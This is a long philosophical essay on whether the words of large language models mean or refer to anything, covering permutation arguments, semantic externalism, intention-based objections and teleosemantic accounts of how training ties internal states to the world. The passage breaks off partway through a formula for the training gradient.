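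A more basic worry is that somebody can know the norms of a practice without being bound by them. An anthropologist might learn to predict a village court's rulings perfectly and still have no power to rule. Floridi and colleagues therefore regard a model's apparent command of meaning as derived from people's normative practices. Brandom's theory strengthens the worry, because it holds that a speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment and can be asked for reasons. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) applies Brandom's ideas to language models and finds several tensions. It places truth and meaning in the exchange between a model and the person talking to it, rather than in the model itself.

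Norms of use also connect words to perception and action, not just to other sentences. English speakers who see a cat may say "this is a cat", and those who hear "the stove is hot" are supposed to keep their hands away. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore argues that even a theory of meaning based on inference requires some interaction with the world. If the role of "rash" includes saying "rash" when one sees a rash, a text-only model can have only part of that role. Piantadosi and Hill would accept this and call it a partial meaning, but it makes Gubelmann's claim that nothing is missing harder to defend.

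### The same pattern, different things

The main objection to this view is that relations between words don't determine which things the words stand for. Suppose a text consists of two sentences, "Ashby is north of Brook" and "Brook is north of Corby." On the intended reading, Ashby is the northernmost of three villages. But "Ashby" could instead stand for the southernmost village and "Corby" for the northernmost, with "north of" meaning south of. Both sentences would still be true, and it would still follow that Ashby is "north of" Corby. A reader who had only the text couldn't tell which reading was right. Adding sentences about compasses or the midday sun wouldn't help, because the new words can be reinterpreted too.

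The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made the argument general. Let an interpretation I assign an object to every name and a set of pairs of objects to every relation word R. Choose any permutation π, a rule that swaps the objects around, and define a new interpretation J:

J(a) = π(I(a)) and J(R) = {(π(x), π(y)) : (x, y) ∈ I(R)}

The pair (J(a), J(b)) then belongs to J(R) exactly when (I(a), I(b)) belongs to I(R). Every sentence keeps its truth value and every valid inference stays valid, although the names now stand for different things. The mathematician Max Newman had made a related point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who thought that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that if any relation may count, any collection with enough things in it can have any structure.

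Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, put the point in terms of training. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same parameters and give the same answers. But if "fever" alone came to mean "broken leg", people would stop writing that paracetamol brings a fever down, and the statistics would change. For the texts to stay the same, the meanings of all the words must shift together, as in Putnam's construction. So the example shows that text can't rule out a reinterpretation of all its words at once.

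Putnam's argument also applies to people, because their beliefs can be reinterpreted just as a text can. Yet hardly anyone concludes that when a doctor says "fever", the word refers to nothing in particular. So something must rule out the deviant readings, and the question is whether language models have it too.

Structure alone may settle which name belongs to which thing, provided that words for relations, such as "miles apart", keep their meaning. Suppose that, according to a text, Ashby is four miles from Brook, Brook is four miles from Corby, and Ashby is eight miles from Corby. The three names can be assigned to the three villages in six ways, and two of them fit these distances, the correct one and its mirror image, which swaps Ashby and Corby. If the gaps are three miles and five instead, only the correct one fits. The richer and less symmetrical the structure, the fewer assignments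 fit.

Søgaard argues that language reflects a fairly stable world, so the structure a model extracts from text resembles the structure of what the text is about. He imagines a radio that receives talk programmes and has a single-pixel camera. From the programmes it learns which colour words are used in similar ways, and from the camera it learns which colours are similar. If the two patterns match, the radio can align them and so learn what "turquoise" refers to, even though nobody has ever named a colour for it. This would fail only if the colours were spaced so evenly that several alignments fitted equally well.

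The experiments so far show that the representations in language models are similar in structure to those in image models and to brain activity, but not that this similarity is enough to match words to pictures or brain scans without known examples. Søgaard compared a text-only model with a model trained on images and looked for the word that belonged to each picture among 79,059 candidates. The right word was among the hundred nearest about two-thirds of the time, far more often than chance. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test using brain scans of people reading Harry Potter. With the larger models, the word a person was reading was among the ten best guesses in up to a quarter of cases, compared with less than 1% by chance and about 6% for an older kind of embedding. Both studies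 used known pairs to work out the alignment, about 950 of them in the brain-scan study.

Li and colleagues, including Søgaard, also answer Newman directly. His objection works only against the claim that there is some relation or other with the right structure. They compare one specific relation, which items are nearest neighbours, in the model and in the brain, and the neighbours could easily have differed. This answers the charge of triviality well, but it leaves open why a match would mean that the model's states are about anything. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of a frog in whose brain the distances between patterns of activity happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain doesn't represent the asteroids, because the resemblance doesn't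 help the frog catch flies.

Williams therefore requires that a system use the resemblance, and that the resemblance help explain why the system succeeds. There is some evidence that models use such resemblances. In one experiment he describes, researchers extracted the change a model makes to its internal state to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same change while the model was processing "China", they pushed it towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Even where it works, the model may be using a resemblance to the statistics of words, which in turn resemble the world, rather than a direct resemblance to the world. Williams thinks which explanation is right depends on what training has made the model succeed at.

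The other possible way to rule out deviant readings is with a few anchors, words tied to their referents by something outside the text. If someone points out Ashby to the reader of the evenly spaced text, the reader can rule out the mirror image. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which language models needed only a few grounded examples to map the rest of a domain, and infer that the models already had the right relations. Søgaard observes that even the octopus might find its own anchor, because it lives through the same mornings and storms as the islanders and could notice which words come over the cable at those times. The bare model doesn't receive its training text alongside the events described, so its anchors have to come from somewhere else, as they did for Julian Michael's octopus when A showed it a few colours.

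### A circuit that obeys the rules for "and"

Conceptual role semantics looks easiest to defend for logical words, which don't seem to name anything. The role of "and" consists of two rules. We can infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and we can infer either one from "A and B". On this view, a model that follows these rules when it uses "and" would mean by it what we mean.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant the theory for the sake of argument and still reject the conclusion. An AND gate, a basic part of a computer chip, outputs a high voltage when both of its inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise. It has the same structure as the rules for "and", but its voltages aren't about anything. The rules describe conjunction only if they apply to claims that can be true or false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's outputs make no claims because the model lacks the necessary intentions,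 so they conclude that its "and" has no meaning either.

The gate has even less claim to mean "and" than they say. If low voltage means "true", the output is "true" whenever at least one input is, so the same hardware computes "or". The gate alone therefore doesn't determine which logical word it stands for, but the way people use "and" in text does distinguish it from "or". People mostly write what they believe is true, and a doctor who has written "fever and rash" goes on to treat the patient as having both, which she wouldn't do after "fever or rash". A model that has learned this difference has something the gate lacks. Piantadosi and Hill similarly say that a symbol means "and" only if it combines in the right way with the symbols for true and false.

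But this reply only enlarges the circuit, and doesn't show that the sentences joined by "and" mean anything. The objection moves the dispute from "and" back to "fever" and "rash". A defender of conceptual roles can't first establish what the logical words mean and then use them to explain the other words, because the meaning of logical words depends on that of the sentences they join.

### Where the view works best

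Mathematics is the clearest case. A prime number is a whole number greater than one that is divisible only by one and itself. Someone who can use the term in proofs, find primes and spot false claims about them would learn nothing more from being shown one. In *Chess pieces, dog smells, and the symbol-grounding problem*, the blogger jacktlab makes the same point about the rook in chess, arguing that all there is to know about it is how it moves and where it starts, and that a Chinese character could name it just as well.

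The permutation objection also matters less here. Merrill and colleagues conceded that a learner that treats "2+6" and "4+4" alike has not thereby learned that they stand for eight. But it might also learn that eight comes after seven, is twice four and is not prime, along with similar facts about all the other numbers. Any objects arranged in the same pattern could then serve as the numbers, and this wouldn't matter to mathematicians, because they study the pattern. Counting the tablets in a dish, however, requires some contact with the tablets.

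Legal and institutional words also fit this view fairly well. A treaty stays in force even if the paper burns, and it is a treaty mostly because of its connection with states, promises and breaches, though someone had to sign it. Theoretical terms fit less consistently. Van Duijn and colleagues list "quark" with "justice" and "prime number" as concepts that perception doesn't directly ground, but physicists use "quark" to refer to something that exists whatever they write about it, and they test their claims with detectors. Many medical terms are similarly mixed. "Bilirubin" is connected with many other terms in physiology, and a laboratory can report the amount in a patient's blood as a number in a sentence. "Yellow" is also connected with other words, as the name of a color between green and orange that is typical of lemons, but applying it to a patient still takes referential competence.

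## Whether a model's words refer because ours do

Putnam's permutation argument showed that one pattern of words fits many different sets of things, so something besides the pattern must tie a word to what it stands for. In the 1970s, Putnam and the American philosopher Saul Kripke helped develop an answer called semantic externalism, which holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, above all the word's history and how other people use it. They had human speakers in mind, but the view appeals to people who think language models refer, because it allows speakers to refer to things they have had no contact with.

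### What Luke knows about Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain externalism using the example of a student called Luke. He first learns of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article claiming that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke texts the claim to a friend, and it seems clear that he has told the friend something false about Peano. Yet his only substantial belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel. An older theory, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, held that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. On that theory, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true.

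Kripke proposed instead that a name's reference passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who talk about him to others. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman even if they couldn't tell Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, separates two parts of this theory. Somebody first fixes the reference of a name, by pointing or by giving a description. Other people then borrow that reference when they hear the name and intend to use it as the person they heard it from did. Much of the dispute about language models concerns that intention.

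Putnam made a similar case for general terms. He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets believed the same things about "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Reference also depends on experts. Plenty of people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, he has still said something false, because his word "beech" refers to whatever botanists call beeches.

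### Text with a history

If ants crawling in sand happened to leave tracks in the shape of "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the tracks wouldn't be about Peano, because nothing would connect them with him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's output may well be more like Luke's message. Each "Peano" in the training data, which Bender and Koller described as form alone, is there because somebody was writing about Peano, using a name that goes back to the man. The model has no access to this history, but the history fixes what Luke's word refers to even though he is wrong about it.

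Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model refers to Peano depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to him. They find the usual reasons for saying it doesn't belong unconvincing, but they don't claim to have proved that models refer. They end with Izzy, a man isolated since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, who learns to exchange messages through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. Most people would accept that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes about him. The case is a good counterexample to the idea that isolation rules out reference. It is less helpful about models, because Izzy has a human brain and presumably wants to tell people things.

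Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history does not in general ground its reference. He draws on work about contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing is the case rather than another. In Putnam's example, history may explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ without explaining why it refers to anything. Similarly, a dinner guest's order explains why she is eating fish rather than beef, but not why she came to dinner. If Ostertag is right, a model's words could have the right history and still lack whatever else reference requires.

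In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which is about AI systems in general, Cappelen and Dever want to remove features peculiar to humans from theories of reference. They build on the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who noticed that a name's reference can change without anyone wanting it to. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, but European travellers misunderstood this and applied the name to the island. Evans proposed that a name refers to the "dominant causal source" of the information a speaker associates with it, roughly the thing that most of the information comes from. Cappelen and Dever drop the requirement that there be a speaker with beliefs, so on their principle a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Koch suggests that for a language model this information would be the stored statistics about the words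 that surround a name.

The principle suits models better than it suits Luke. He associates a single claim with "Peano", and that claim arguably goes back to something Gödel did, so the principle might make Gödel the referent. A large model has learned from many texts about Peano's axioms, his career and the simplified Latin he invented, so one careless article makes little difference.

Koch also extends the argument from names to words for kinds, such as "gold", "tiger" and "pneumococcus", and to social kinds such as money. "Jaundice" would presumably qualify, as a word for whatever condition certain yellow-eyed patients had. Baggio and Murphy, who locate meaning in the mind, object that externalism covers only a narrow class of words, and that "I" and "here" have no fitting referent when a model produces them. They are right that a theory of names doesn't explain all of language, but most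 of what a model writes about jaundice doesn't depend on what "I" refers to.

### A bat in the window

Bender and Koller argue that a model fails to learn communicative intent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that without that intent, the model's own words mean nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and naturally assumes she is talking about a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has nevertheless said something false. Since the situation and her audience both favour the cricket-bat reading, her intention must have made the difference.

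Pronouns and words like "tall" work in a similar way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" seems to refer to Maya, unless we know that Sita is short-sighted. Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm, is tall if the speaker is comparing him with other children his age and short if she is comparing him with people in general.

Not every word is ambiguous in this way, so the argument needs a further step. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that any string of sounds could have meant anything under other conventions, and that conventions differ from place to place. The word "boot" means footwear in Toronto but can mean part of a car in London. To use a word with its conventional meaning, they argue, a speaker has to follow one set of conventions rather than another, and this also takes intentions and beliefs. These needn't be conscious. Sita has one concept for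 the animal and another for the piece of equipment, and her intention consists in the first concept having led her to speak.

They then argue that models lack even unconscious intentions of this kind. A program cuts text into tokens for efficiency, so many tokens aren't units of meaning. "Bat" enters the network as the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, and the same type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so the network has no information that its vectors stand for words. When someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, her answer comes from her memories of the F train, whereas a model, on their account, has only memories of which tokens tend to go together.

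A description of a model's parts leaves out intentions, but that by itself doesn't show that the model has none. The blogger anotherpanacea observes in *Denotation Without Answerability* that a true description of neurons firing would leave out human intentions in the same way. This comparison gives no reason to think that models do have intentions.

People learn a lot from the outputs, which is odd if the outputs mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker produced the words. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. She takes "bat" to refer to the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant, obviously false and uninformative. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that she can come to know in this way that bats fly, although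 nobody has told her so.

Ersatz meaning serves a reader who wants to know about bats nearly as well as real meaning would. It serves less well when the context allows more than one reading. Doctors have used "MS" for both morphine sulfate and magnesium sulfate, two very different drugs. A nurse who finds "MS" in a colleague's note can ask him which he meant. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model that wrote "MS" meant neither, so its reply to her question would be another string to interpret, not a report of what it had meant.

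### Does borrowing a name take an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can cite Kripke himself against the externalists. He wrote that whoever receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark lacks this intention, so his "Napoleon" doesn't refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since small children can refer even though they can't say anything coherent about speech communities. They leave open whether a model could have such an intention.

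Koch assumes that models have no intentions and argues that they can borrow reference anyway. He says people mostly use names automatically, so once they have learned a name, they keep its reference as long as they don't intend to use it differently. But when they first learn it, something has to ensure that they will go on using it as others do. In people this is an intention, and Koch thinks a model's design has the same effect, because training makes the model use words as its texts use them. Kripke wanted to exclude cases like giving the name "Napoleon" to a pet aardvark, and Koch sees no reason why only an intention could exclude them.

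The aardvark example shows that deciding to use a name differently breaks the chain, which Kripke and Koch both accept. It doesn't settle whether keeping the chain intact requires a positive intention. But Koch's substitute for that intention is permissive. A parrot's gift for imitation also ensures that it keeps making the sounds its owner makes, and few people would say that the parrot refers to Napoleon. Koch can answer that he is asking what the words refer to, not whether whatever produced them was referring to anyone. In that sense, a recording of a lecture on Napoleon contains words that refer to Napoleon, though the recorder intended nothing. This position is consistent, but it gives a model no better claim to refer than the recorder has.

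Koch also overstates his case when he says that the design rules out using "Napoleon" for an aardvark. If a user tells a chatbot that she has an aardvark named Napoleon and asks what to feed him, it will use the name for the aardvark. Koch's theory can cover this, because he allows that a model can borrow a reference from a chat message for the length of that chat. But then the model isn't tied to the most common use of a name in its training data, and the conversation determines which chain a particular "Napoleon" belongs to.

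Some of Koch's critics think that models' words can have meaning without the chain. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls the appeal to a causal theory needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names are links in human chains, but allows that its outputs can be meaningful, and true or false, because of what its designers intended. Similarly, a thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought about, because its maker intended the figures to stand for temperatures. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, find this comparison unsatisfactory for models. If one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are and another built an identical model to serve as a chatbot, it would be strange if only the chatbot's sentences meant anything.

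### Many people, one name

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to Cappelen and Dever that millions of men are called Muhammad, while a model has a single vector for the name. This vector may have no dominant causal source. Or its source may be the boxer Muhammad Ali, in which case the name would refer to him even when the model is giving another Muhammad his credit score.

They are right about the vector with which a name enters the network, but the layers then adjust it to the surrounding words. Thomas Hodgkin described the lymphoma that bears his name, and Dorothy Hodgkin worked out the structures of vitamin B12 and insulin. Their surname starts as the same tokens. By the later layers, the model's state at "Hodgkin" after "the crystallographer Dorothy" differs from its state after "the pathologist Thomas". This difference helps make the model more likely to mention a Nobel Prize in the first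 text and swollen lymph nodes in the second. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that inherited reference needs states of this kind. Chains of use connect "Paris" with both the French capital and a town in Texas, and something in the model has to select between them.

We can refine Cappelen and Dever's principle to use these states. We can look for the source of the information the model is using in this context, rather than the source of everything connected with "Hodgkin", and both examples then have a clear answer. The bank's customer is harder, because the principle mentions only information from training, and the training data may contain nothing about him. His name and score reach the model in the prompt, so the obvious fix is to count information from the prompt as well. This isn't artificial, since Luke may have read about Peano a minute before he sent his message.

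The same internal states bear on the example of Sita's bat. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, an unconscious intention consists in a representation of one thing rather than another explaining what the speaker says. A model processing the word "bat" in a text about caves is in a different state from one processing it in a text about cricket, and the difference helps explain what the model writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that either state represents a bat. They may be right, but then the argument no longer depends on ambiguity. It depends on whether a model's internal states can be about anything, which the examples with Sita don't help to answer.

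Context doesn't always settle what a word refers to. If a user asks a model for any English sentence and it writes "A bat is stuck in the window", there may be no fact about whether "bat" means the animal or a baseball bat. The same could be said of a teacher who writes the sentence on the board as a spelling exercise. Such cases don't show that "jaundice" means nothing in a model's answer about jaundice.

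### Copies of pages that nobody wrote

Lederman and Mahowald ask how much a model's words could mean if the model had no beliefs, desires or intentions. They develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into a faulty copier and was copied by accident. The copy's reference derives from the page's, which derives from the author's.

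But models write sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these could have derived meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs. One copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to Shakespeare, but if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is a fluke, like the ants' tracks. A second program takes an existing sentence and replaces the name with another, so it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is new and false, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that it means something, because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original.

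They think intelligibility carries over from the training texts to a language model's output. Grammar alone would not be enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Their rough test is to ask what would happen with other training data. A model that learned from intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one that learned from gibberish would produce gibberish. The underlying mechanism doesn't matter, just as a photocopier copies words even though it responds to ink and not to words. If they are right, the fact that a model's tokens aren't units of meaning is no objection to it.

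Lederman and Mahowald doubt that derived meaning explains everything. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name and give facts about the person under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, had a part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it is unlikely that any text in the training data uses it for him, so the model probably isn't copying an existing use. Lederman and Mahowald also doubt that the reference comes from the people who rate answers in post-training, the designers, the user or the reader. A simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. For anyone who takes that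 view seriously, such cases are evidence that models have them.

The example may not require so much. Kripke allowed that a speaker can fix a new name's reference with a description, and Koch notes that a model could in principle do this too. The passage about Marion Starlight describes one particular man, using words whose reference the model could have borrowed, such as "Committee of Public Safety". So a new name might get its reference from old ones. Anyone who thinks naming requires a decision will reply that the model still hasn't made one.

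### The same statistics, other meanings

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson's text means, because the copier preserves it, but they deny that a model preserves anything similar. If "intelligible" only means that readers can find an interpretation, they say, then Lederman and Mahowald have described ersatz meaning. If it means that the reader's interpretation matches the producer's, a model has no interpretation to match. A photocopier has none either, but a reader can still understand a photocopy by interpreting the text as its author did. The problem with a model's new sentence is that no person wrote all of it.

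They also return to English*, whose texts have the same statistics as ours but different meanings, and so would yield the same model. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistics and not to intelligibility. But the example changes what the texts mean while leaving them intelligible to people who speak English*, so it isn't the test that Lederman and Mahowald proposed. A photocopier would also fail the English* test, since it makes the same marks from a page of English* as from the matching page of English.

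It is also doubtful that a community could speak English* in our world. For their texts to keep the same statistics as ours, its members would have to shift the meanings of all their words together, as in Putnam's construction. Such a shift can be defined formally, but suppose an English* surgeon reads "remove the appendix". If she does exactly what our surgeons do, it is hard to see how her word could refer to anything but the appendix, since that is what she was taught to call by that name and what she removes. If she does something else, she will normally have different things to write about afterwards.

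The supposition becomes coherent once the world changes along with the language. People on a mirror-image Earth could use "left" for what we would call right and still write the same books as we do. Twin Earth, before its inhabitants had chemistry, was a case of this kind. Externalists can readily say that two models with identical parameters would refer to different things if their texts came from different places, just as two internally identical people refer to different liquids by "water". Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that nothing inside the model reflects the difference, but Putnam said the same of the speakers on Earth and Twin Earth.

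Externalists do have to accept the strange conclusion that two identical models could differ in whether their words refer. Suppose that, by astronomical luck, the ants left tracks matching, letter for letter, all the text a model was trained on. A second model trained in the same way on the tracks would have the same parameters, but its words would refer to nothing, because no one had used the marks to refer. It would still give the same answers to every question about jaundice, and a patient who followed its advice would fare the same.

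## The view that training itself ties internal states to the world

On the externalist view, two models with identical parameters can refer to different things because their training texts have different histories. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that history matters, but they also examine how training changes a model's internal states and why it produces these states rather than others. They draw on teleosemantics, the view that an internal state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about.

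### What a frog's detector is for

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, a function in this sense comes from past selection, so an organ can have a function it fails to perform. For example, a pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if disease prevents it from doing so.

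Teleosemantics applies the same idea to states that carry information. One thing carries information about another if finding the first makes the second more likely. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nobody thinks they represent it. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) contrasts tree rings with a frog catching a fly. When a fly crosses its view, cells in the frog's retina fire and its tongue strikes. Frogs whose cells responded to flies got to eat, unlike frogs whose cells responded to shadows. Today's frogs have these cells because the cells gave their ancestors information about where flies were.

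This history makes misrepresentation possible. If someone rolls a metal pellet past the frog and the cells fire, the frog has represented the pellet as a fly. A theory based only on causes would have trouble explaining this error, because pellets also make the cells fire, so the cells would stand for "fly or pellet" and would never be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) credits the philosopher Jerry Fodor with the argument that causes alone can't determine what a state represents.

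Selection can occur without successive generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals on which learning also gives states their functions, and one on which a process only has to keep some variants and discard others, without copying any. Applying the view to language models requires a proposal of this kind, because the models don't reproduce.

### A tablet that causes a cough

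Coelho Mollo and Millière published the final version of their paper in February 2026. They argue that an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

1. The state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Ramipril, a common blood-pressure drug, gives some patients a dry cough. Doctors notice, researchers count the cases, and leaflets and textbooks report the findings, while patients complain on web forums. A model trained on these texts develops an internal state that makes it more likely to produce the word "cough" when the subject is ramipril. If the drug didn't cause coughing, people would have written different things and the model would have a different state. This causal chain is long, but Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that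 most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on a long chain.

Williams doubts that such chains carry much information, because people often use words when the things they name are absent, imaginary or long gone. A single mention of a cough is weak evidence that someone is coughing, but the information about ramipril is in the pattern across many texts. The sentence "unlike ramipril, losartan rarely causes a cough" contributes to that pattern even if nobody is coughing when it is written.

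The second condition is harder to meet, since next-token prediction appears to select only for predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns post-training. Suppose a model gives two answers to a question about ramipril's common side effects, one listing a dry cough and the other weight gain. A human rater told to reward accuracy prefers the first. Training then makes answers like the first more likely by adjusting each parameter according to its influence on the answer. This strengthens internal states that helped to produce "cough" and weakens those that helped to produce "weight gain". After many such comparisons, the model has its internal states partly because they carried correct information about drugs.

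On this view, the model can misrepresent things. Losartan treats the same condition as ramipril, and the two names turn up in similar texts. If a user asks about losartan and the state for cough-causing drugs becomes active, leading the model to wrongly warn her to expect a cough, the state has failed at what training selected it to do. A state can still represent something even if it doesn't succeed often. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals may "see" many predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator.

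However, the argument has a gap, because raters can't ask about every drug. If none asked about ramipril, post-training may have selected only a general tendency to report what the model had already learned, and not the state concerned with coughing. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects on which post-training emphasised accuracy, so only their more tentative argument about text prediction covers much of what a model writes.

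The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that models were already impressive without post-training, so it would be odd if such a relatively marginal procedure made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaning are separate matters, since very simple animals have states that are about things. Their reply is sound, and post-training has also become much less marginal since Grindrod wrote.

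Defenders of this view, like externalists, accept that identical models can differ in what their states are about. If a model's parameters were set at random and happened to match a trained model's, its states would be about nothing until further training began to give them functions. Similarly, if ordinary text prediction happened to produce exactly the parameters that another model reached only after post-training, the first model's states would lack whatever content the second model's states owed to post-training.

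### When predicting text might be enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more cautiously, that text prediction alone can sometimes give states the right function, and they appeal to compression to explain why. The training penalty for a token, measured with base-2 logarithms, equals the number of bits that an ideal code based on the model's probabilities would need to record it. Reducing the penalty therefore means finding a shorter code for the text. People can report one fact in thousands of ways, and a model that stores the fact once needs less information to predict all those reports than a model that memorises each sentence. Training should then favour states that track the fact.

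The weakness of this argument is that training rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Many web pages repeat the myth that we use only ten per cent of our brains, and an internal state that tracks the myth predicts those pages better than one that tracks the brain. This problem is much smaller in formal domains. Coelho Mollo and Millière's chief example is a model that was trained on records of the board game Othello and developed states that track the board and influence its choice of move. The moves in Othello determine where the discs are, so a list of legal moves can't be wrong about their positions. Predicting the text well and getting the facts right almost always go together in such a domain, which is probably why the argument works best there.

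They make a similar suggestion about examples in a prompt. A user might list some colour names with the amounts of red, green and blue in each, then ask for the values for "cyan". The examples set a task whose answer can be right or wrong about a colour, and the model may form a state whose function is to get it right, though only during that conversation.

### Cameras and robot bodies

If a history of selection is what makes a model's states about the world, a model doesn't need a camera or a body, and having one doesn't guarantee that its states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and argue that it may represent only patterns in pixels and words because nothing in its training rewarded truth about the world. They also discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot carries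 out. The robot's successes and failures never altered the language model, so the robot's body didn't help the model's states refer to things in the world. In their 2026 post, they add that there is a stronger case for newer robot models, because their training does depend on the results of their actions.

The verdict on SayCan follows from the theory, but the verdict on CLIP is less secure. A caption that mentions a dog usually goes with a picture of one because there was a dog in front of the camera, and a state that tracks dogs is an efficient way to match the caption to the picture. If compression can favour states that track an Othello board, it might also favour a state that tracks dogs.

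### Thermostats and raters

In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from a PID controller, a device that can hold an oven at a set temperature. The controller reacts to how far the temperature is from the target, how much error has built up and how fast the error is changing. Engineers adjust the strength of each reaction until the oven holds its temperature. The controller's internal reading carries information about the temperature, and the engineers kept the settings that used that information well, so the controller seems to meet both conditions.

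Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this comparison. They already say that neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about edges, and a controller whose sensor sits too near the heating element does seem to get the temperature wrong. The comparison is a problem only for someone who hoped that reference would bring understanding. It does make the conclusion more modest, though, because we can't learn much about what is special in language models from a property they share with ovens.

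A more awkward difficulty is that people do the selecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that selection must be non-intentional if teleosemantics is to explain content in natural terms, and raters have beliefs and purposes. If the model's state is about coughs because a rater was thinking about coughs, the theory has explained one case of content by another, which would be circular as an account of how anything came to be about anything. But Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether a model's states are about things without a reader to interpret them, and they allow that this depends on people who already had meaningful thoughts. Similarly, breeders deliberately chose pointers that point at game birds, but a pointer's perception of a partridge is still about the partridge.

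Raters can also be wrong. Cojocariu points out that raters compare answers with their own beliefs, and that the model receives only a number. It is therefore unclear whether training has selected states that track the truth or states that track what seems true to raters. Teleosemantics has long had a similar problem in deciding whether a frog's cells represent flies, food or small dark moving things. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions is convincing.

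The model's case is worse than the frog's in one respect, because a model gets the full reward for a convincing falsehood, while a frog gets no nourishment from a pellet that looks like a fly. If every rater believed that losartan commonly causes a cough, training would strengthen the false answer. A defender can reply that most accurate answers were rewarded because raters had checked that they were accurate, so truth still explains why the states survived. This is reasonable where raters have good sources, and more so where a program runs the model's code or checks its sums. It is much less convincing where raters can judge little except how plausible an answer sounds.

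### One hook or a whole profile

Rhee accepts most of the account but objects to how it describes reference. Saying that a representation "hooks onto" a thing suggests a link from one word to one object, a view Rhee calls referential atomism. He thinks people refer to things using profiles, which are organised sets of descriptions, contrasts, inferences and corrections. For example, someone who can talk about ramipril knows that it lowers blood pressure and differs from losartan, and would correct a friend who called it an antibiotic.

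Rhee argues that training shapes profiles of this kind because it never adjusts one association alone. The model gives each candidate token v a score z, and turns the scores into probabilities. For the training penalty L, the slope with respect to each score is:

∂L/∂z(v) = p(v) − 1 if v is the token that comes next, and p(v) otherwise

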